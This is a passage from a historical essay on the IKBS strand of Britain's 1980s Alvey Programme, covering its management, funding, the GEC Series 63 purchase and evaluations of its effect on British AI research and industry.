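A study group under John Taylor planned the strand. SERC and the industry department set it up while ministers were still considering the Alvey report, and it took six months, publishing its findings in August 1983. Its members included Kowalski of Imperial, Jim Howe of Edinburgh, Aaron Sloman of Sussex and Karen Sparck Jones of Cambridge. These members' four universities later had the most IKBS projects, though this need not be suspicious, because leading AI researchers would naturally come from the leading departments.

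SERC then had trouble finding a director. None of the prominent academics it approached wanted to leave research for a management job, and it could not offer enough to bring anyone back from America. Thomas, who had helped plan the Abingdon workshop, agreed to do the job temporarily and stayed for almost three and a half years. He was SERC's director of information technology at the same time.

Thomas had unusual freedom to spend. Directors in the Alvey office could approve up to £250,000 on their own authority. The limit was £200,000 for SERC's information engineering committee and £300,000 for its engineering board, whose planned cuts had helped to start the campaign in 1981. SERC's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory also gave him plenty of help. Chilton Computing's *The Informatics Department 1984-1994* records that the department there grew from 41 staff to 102 by 1987, mainly to support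 Alvey.

Thomas was helped by an advisory committee, which in mid-1985 had twelve members: five academics, two technologists from the Ministry of Defence and five people from companies. Edinburgh and Imperial had seats, but ICL and GEC, the two companies with the most projects, had none. Keliher argues that large electronics firms steered the Alvey Programme as a whole towards their own short-term interests. He makes a good case that this happened in microchips, but his argument fits IKBS less well. ICL and Plessey received a lot of money, but academics had written the plan and the director came from a research council.

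Applicants for Alvey money had to show that their work was relevant, that the partners would gain from cooperating and that they could exploit the results. Alvey staff often discussed a proposal with the applicants and suggested changes or different partners before it was final. Some of the partnerships they arranged were between direct rivals, or a manufacturer and its customers, and led to long contract disputes. Thomas reported at the 1985 conference that Alvey had approved 72 of 158 applications for the strand's research themes. The number of approved projects passed 80 the following year, so Oakley's fear that the research side would never fill up proved premature.

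In "uncle" projects, a university did long-range research and a company advised and supported it, which required less of the company than full collaboration did. These projects suited IKBS, where much of the work was too far from a product for a firm to pay half the cost. But they depended on SERC grants, and in 1985 SERC thought it was about to run out of cash. It had used a computer program to forecast spending, and it stopped releasing money when actual spending approached the forecast. The freeze delayed uncle projects and the joint projects that relied on university partners. By the end of the year SERC had greatly underspent. Ostler lists the failure to take uncle projects seriously enough among the many regrets in Oakley's memoir of the programme.

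### Teaching companies about expert systems

The strand spent £1.4 million on "awareness", which meant teaching people outside the research groups what the techniques could do. The most intensive method was the journeyman scheme, in which trainees worked on a problem relevant to their own employer. Most of the 29 organisations that took part had only one trainee.

The community clubs could involve many more companies. Ray (1990) studied nine of them, each for a different sector of British business, in *Transferring expert system technology to potential users*. Members were companies that might want an expert system but had little or no experience of one. An independent contractor built a medium-sized system on a subject relevant to the sector, and the members learned by following its development and using it. One such club produced RESCU, the system that ran at an ICI chemical plant.

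A club let a company find out whether expert systems were useful to it before hiring specialists or paying for a whole system. But the contractor did most of the difficult work, so although a member could learn what a good system looked like and how long it took to build, it would still need someone with a journeyman's training to build the next one. The strand also provided starter packs and taped lectures for people who wanted only an introduction.

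### The GEC Series 63

Alvey also wanted its university researchers to have standard computers running Unix, an operating system available on many manufacturers' machines, so that groups could share software more easily. Bob Hopgood, who ran the Informatics Department at Rutherford, recalled in Archives of IT's *Bob Hopgood* (2024) that his staff bought about ten machines from the British suppliers GEC and Systime, installed them and connected them to the network.

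The GEC machine was the Series 63. Our Computer Heritage's *GEC Computers Ltd* (2015) traces it to a 1978 project with AB Dick, a Chicago copying-equipment company that proved a very difficult partner. GEC announced the computer in May 1983 and planned six models, but produced only two. The first ten machines went to Alvey's academic sites early in 1984. GEC sold only about 22 in all, so the programme was by far the computer's most important customer.

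Six of the ten sites already had a VAX, a popular American computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation, and researchers soon said they preferred it to the new GEC Series 63. GEC's computer subsidiary was in serious financial trouble by 1984 and stopped developing the Series 63. Many of the universities' Series 63s ended up storing files for workstations from Sun, another American company.

Oakley later called the purchase of ten GEC computers "an expensive mistake". According to Ostler, the only grounds for it were patriotic. There was a reasonable argument for buying British, since Alvey existed to strengthen the country's computer industry and GEC needed customers for its new machine. But the researchers were supposed to compete with groups in America and Japan, and they had to do it using an untried computer. Testing one or two first would have cost little.

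The IKBS researchers suffered more than the software engineers. One likely reason is that AI groups relied on specialised languages such as Prolog, which someone had to get working on each new type of computer. Georghiou recalls an Alvey project that was held up because its contract required British hardware. Someone compared using it to driving a Trabant instead of a Ferrari. He does not name the computer, so this may have been a different machine.

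Nobody seems to have worked out how much money and working time were lost through the Series 63 mistake. Ostler complained that Oakley's memoir gives no figure for either, and doubted whether Oakley had ever asked for one. The purchase price would be only part of the loss, because researchers also spent time getting their programs to run on the Series 63, and many of these researchers later moved to American machines anyway.

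## Did the strand rebuild British AI research?

Erik Arnold, who evaluated the IKBS strand in 1988, judged it a big success in reviving British AI, according to the summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*. That is true only if Britain had more AI research capacity at the end of the 1980s than at the start, the strand caused much of the increase, and the increase outlasted the money. Capacity almost certainly grew, and the strand probably deserves a good part of the credit, but ministers dropped the long-term plan before anyone could find out whether it worked. The progress of British companies in AI, which is a separate question, was less encouraging.

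### Did research capacity grow?

Arnold (1989) wrote that the strand had strengthened "the cadre of academic researchers" and was beginning to foster AI skills in industry, despite some weaknesses in its strategy. *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991) covered the whole programme for the trade department and the research council. Guy's team, from the universities of Sussex and Manchester, had followed Alvey as it ran. According to Georghiou, a member of the team, it found a stronger academic research base in IKBS and a new competence in industry. The team mainly checked whether Alvey had met its objectives, which is easier than working out what would have happened without it.

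Ringrose (1994), in *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, a thesis on British policy towards European research, also concluded that the strand had strengthened the main AI centres and increased the number of academics in the field. However, Ringrose relied on Arnold's review, and Arnold had written with Guy and been a visiting fellow at the Sussex research unit where Guy worked. The three judgements are therefore not independent, though they may well be right.

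The best evidence would be a count of AI lecturers, research students and departments in 1982 and again in 1990. Arnold gave a much vaguer starting point of very few scientists and probably one department able to do the research. By 1987, 36 universities and polytechnics had joined IKBS projects, but comparing that number with Arnold's one department would be a very misleading measure of growth, because a university could join a project without having an AI department and some of the projects were about parallel computers.

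The number of grant applications also casts doubt on Arnold's account of British AI before the programme. By the 1985 conference, the strand had received 158 applications for its research themes. A country with one capable department could hardly have produced so many in two years. Either British AI was in better shape than Arnold thought, or researchers from neighbouring subjects moved in when money became available, and probably both. In either case, it is more accurate to say that the strand expanded British AI research than that it rebuilt it.

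There is less evidence about the quality of the research. In about 1987 an anonymous Alvey insider compared British work with the rest of the world's. This person thought British speech research was as good as anyone's, given its resources, and that the work on computer architecture was "probably the envy of the world". Vision research, in the insider's view, had started well because several very good people had come back from America. Knowledge-based systems were only "reasonable", and in logic programming "we still end up buying American tools". An insider had reason to be generous, so the admission about tools is more convincing than the praise. The return of the vision researchers also matters because emigration had been one of the worst effects of the 1970s cutbacks.

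Michie accepted that Alvey had supported some areas "of high importance and quality", including logic programming, and that Britain's AI winter might be nearing its end. But he objected that Alvey's officials had avoided AI that combined psychology with computing, as AI research at Edinburgh had done before 1973. This is a good argument against the claim that the strand restored what Britain had lost, but a weaker one against the claim that AI research grew. Michie also somewhat overstated his objection, since the strand had research clubs for vision and for speech and language, which psychologists also study.

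### Would it have grown anyway?

AI research in Britain would probably have received more money even without Alvey. In 1981 SERC drew up plans for a "specially promoted programme" in artificial intelligence, which it moved into Alvey after ministers approved the larger scheme. Ringrose thinks SERC might otherwise have gone ahead alone. Some of the work on new computers also started before Alvey. In the late 1970s the research council's Distributed Computing Systems programme paid for research at Manchester and Imperial, and Alvey continued some of its projects.

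The strand should therefore get credit only for what it added to SERC's own plan. That was probably still a lot, because SERC was short of money and its own programme would have had no backing from an industry department and little to offer companies.

Worldwide enthusiasm for expert systems would have attracted students and sponsors to AI in Britain whatever the government did. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, recalled that after the Japanese announced their plans, AI scientists who had worked in "a remote backwater" were suddenly "feted and funded". But the enthusiasm also meant that companies and foreign universities wanted to hire the same few people. Georghiou recalls that difficulty in recruiting and keeping staff held back the IKBS work. Alvey grants may have helped as much by giving researchers a reason to stay in Britain as by paying for particular projects.

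The third possible cause is ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. It normally paid half the cost of projects in which companies and universities from different countries worked together. Governments approved its first five-year phase in February 1984, with a budget of about £426 million for the whole Community.

ESPRIT explains little of the growth in the leading departments. Roger Needham of Cambridge told Ringrose that the best universities had preferred Alvey, while the next rank went to ESPRIT. British organisations took part in 34 of the 51 ESPRIT projects in advanced information processing, the nearest equivalent to IKBS, a lower share than in any other part of ESPRIT except computer-integrated manufacturing. Ringrose attributes this to Alvey, which was already paying for much of this research in Britain. In computer architecture, which had no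 separate Alvey programme until 1986, British researchers took part in ESPRIT much more. For universities outside the leading group, ESPRIT may have mattered as much as Alvey or more.

By the 1985 conference the strand had rejected 80 applications, slightly more than it had approved. An evaluator could have measured the strand's effect more directly by comparing groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one, counting their staff, students and publications five years later. Without such a comparison, the most plausible conclusion is that British AI would have grown without the strand, but later and by less.

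### What happened after Alvey

Alvey's managers did not want the programme to end after five years. In February 1986 they announced a committee under Sir Austin Bide, the chairman of the drug company Glaxo, to plan what should follow. The IT86 committee, as people called it, had 22 members and consulted about 180 people through its subcommittees. In November it proposed a five-year programme costing about £1 billion:

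| Part of the Bide plan | Total (£ million) | From government (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of information technology | 500 or more | 125 |
| Research, including IKBS | 550 | 300 |

The government's share included Britain's £135 million contribution to ESPRIT. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reports that academic researchers would have received $75 million of the $800 million for research. That is about £50 million at the exchange rate the article implies, and it would have had to cover every branch of information technology. SERC's Alvey grants to universities had already reached £68.5 million by 1986, so even if ministers had accepted the whole plan, it might not have given university AI groups more than they already had.

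The committee was not very independent. Several of Alvey's managers, including Oakley and Thomas, took part. Bide told Ringrose that people had "talked themselves into a format" before the committee began. Ringrose argues that civil servants designed the plan to protect their budgets and responsibilities. That may be true, but there was also a respectable case for continuing with IKBS, since the original Alvey committee had wanted ten years for it.

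Geoffrey Pattie, the minister for information technology, called the report "impressive and constructive" and then put it aside while European governments argued about their joint research budget. Two officials told Ringrose that by April 1987 Pattie had approved the applications scheme in full and a smaller version of the research scheme. He planned to ask Margaret Thatcher for her agreement after the June election, but he lost his job before he could. The new trade and industry secretary, Lord Young, wanted the government to do less for industry and to rely more on European research. People began calling the report "IT92" because he and his deputy took so long to answer it.

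The programme that did follow was much smaller. Ostler gives its budget as less than £60 million over three years, compared with £200 million over five for Alvey. Annual funding fell by more than half, from £40 million to under £20 million. These totals do not support Ostler's claim that the government cut off 90% of the money for collaboration within Britain, unless he meant a narrower kind of funding. The new programme also had stricter limits on payments to companies, and companies were slow to apply for two years.

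These totals cover all of information technology, so IKBS may have lost more or less than half its money. It certainly lost its long-term plan, which officials had forgotten by 1988. Ostler thought the longer timescale had stopped being a priority by the time the Bide committee met. Oakley believed that Alvey had made it natural for speech and language researchers to work together, but Ostler found in 1990 that nobody could design a joint project acceptable to the two fields' separate committees.

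Timothy Walker, who directed the successor programme, argued against repeating Alvey. If it had reduced the barriers to collaboration, the job was done, and if it had not, trying again would not help. This is reasonable for companies that had never worked with a university before Alvey and now knew how, but it does not work for research groups, which need salaries and equipment every year however well they get on with their partners. Ostler called Walker's argument the best intellectual case for what came after Alvey, but he also thought it was naive to create a research community and then cut off its money. Cutting the funding made researchers less certain that anyone valued their work.

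European money filled part of the gap. In April 1988 governments approved a second phase of ESPRIT, worth about £1,056 million across the Community, with a basic research section intended mainly for academics. In the Commons that month, the Labour MP Jeremy Bray complained that ministers had substituted ESPRIT for a British programme and left "a void" in support for the British partners (Hansard 1988). He was mainly worried about applying new techniques. University researchers had less reason to complain, provided they could find foreign partners.

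Ostler thought in 1990 that Britain arguably still had a fair share of the world's best researchers in information technology. This is only an impression, and it covers far more than AI, but it suggests that the end of Alvey did not immediately cause another exodus. Georghiou believes that the lack of commercial follow-up contributed to a second AI winter, less obvious than the first. Enthusiasm for expert systems also faded in other countries, so the British government was not solely responsible. The national commitment to fund AI researchers ended with the programme, though those Alvey had supported probably remained.

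### Did British companies learn to use AI?

For Alvey's 1986 annual report, monitoring officers rated 185 industrial projects on their progress and on their exploitation, meaning commercial use of the results. These are the percentages for IKBS, with the exploitation ratings for two other parts of the programme:

| Ratings (%) | Excellent | Good | Average | Poor | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKBS, progress | 7 | 17 | 56 | 17 | 3 |
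| IKBS, exploitation | 3 | 23 | 51 | 13 | 10 |
| VLSI, exploitation | 5 | 38 | 41 | 11 | 5 |
| Software engineering, exploitation | 8 | 31 | 46 | 15 | 0 |

About a quarter of the IKBS projects were rated good or excellent at exploitation, compared with 43% in VLSI and 39% in software engineering. The IKBS researchers were at least as competent, since 24% of their projects were rated good or excellent on progress, the same as in VLSI and more than the 15% in software engineering. Their results were harder to sell, as one would expect of research that was meant to be further from the market.

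The ratings are a rough guide at best, because they come from the officials who oversaw the projects, date from about halfway through the programme, and leave out purely academic work. The IKBS percentages are consistent with a total of about 30 projects, which would mean that only one was rated excellent at exploitation.

Guy's team found that academics in the IKBS projects were particularly critical of their industrial partners, and that few firms were willing or able to use the results. Across Alvey, companies learned more from academics than academics did from them, which may explain some of the irritation. Companies also had grounds for complaint. Ringrose, again drawing on Arnold, concluded that the strand had failed to move academic research closer to practical applications.

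Ringrose also says that very little IKBS work took place in industry. This is hard to reconcile with the figures Ringrose reproduces from Guy's evaluation, in which firms received £11.8 million of government money for IKBS, excluding computer architecture, and academics received £7.8 million. Since Alvey paid half of a company's costs, the firms' work should have cost more than £23 million in total. The figures may leave out grants for uncle projects, and including them would raise the academics' share. Even so, companies did substantial research, and the more serious problem was that they turned little of it into products.

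D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, both consultants, looked at companies that were using expert systems, whether or not they had Alvey grants. They updated a 1984 survey by approaching 15 organisations: five from the earlier survey, five more users, and five consultancies or software houses. They visited all but one of their original choices. They reported that most large organisations now had an expert systems team, but few had achieved much with it. The most experienced had 8 to 12 systems in everyday use, and a slightly larger group had two to five. Some companies famous for their work in the field had not yet put any systems into use.

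Most of the systems were simple. A typical one took three months to two years of one person's time to build and gave advice on a very narrow subject. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins insisted that nothing in them resembled human reasoning. This did not disappoint them, because simple systems were cheap and users often liked them. Some oil industry systems had reached more than 100 sites. British businesses mostly used shells from British suppliers that ran on personal computers, while expensive American workstations and software had made little impact.

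The survey cannot show how many British companies used expert systems or how quickly the number was growing. The consultants chose organisations likely to have interesting experience, and they said the sample was not representative. Secrecy biased the results in the other direction, because companies said least about their most valuable systems. The consultants also left out the banks, which they thought were not ready to talk. Nor can the survey show whether Alvey made any difference, since it did not compare companies that had received help with similar companies that had not. The survey began as work for the Alvey Directorate, which makes its modest findings a little more credible.

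Ostler saw no evidence that Alvey's insistence on collaboration had made industry adopt new technology faster. This conflicts with Arnold's view less than it seems to, because Arnold was mainly judging whether Britain had more AI researchers and whether companies had become willing to experiment. Ostler was asking whether companies were using the technology, and he readily agreed that Alvey had produced a "respectable body of research". Among the programme's failures, he listed that Britain now had less of a VLSI industry than when Alvey began. The only item about AI on his list was that the Lighthill report still had defenders.

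A country can have good AI researchers and a weak AI industry, so commercial failure does not prove that the research strand failed. But the government was paying for research in the hope of a stronger industry. When Patrick Jenkin announced Alvey in 1983, he told the Commons that it would "ensure for British industry secure access to the new technology". The IKBS strand did much less well by that test.

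Oakley, who directed the whole Alvey Programme, credited it in *Look Back in Alvey* with creating a pool of skilled people and improving collaboration, but admitted that it had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blamed high interest rates for discouraging investment. Georghiou puts more of the blame on the programme's design. The Thatcher government disliked paying for anything close to the market, so Alvey could fund early research but did little to involve users, train enough people or find patient investors. High interest rates may well have hurt, but they do not explain why academics found so few capable partners.

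The House of Lords report *AI in the UK* returned to the question in 2018. It included an appendix on earlier government policy towards AI and revisited the evaluation of Alvey by Guy's team. Georghiou welcomed this and argued that a new national effort should not repeat Alvey's mistake of relying on research funding alone.
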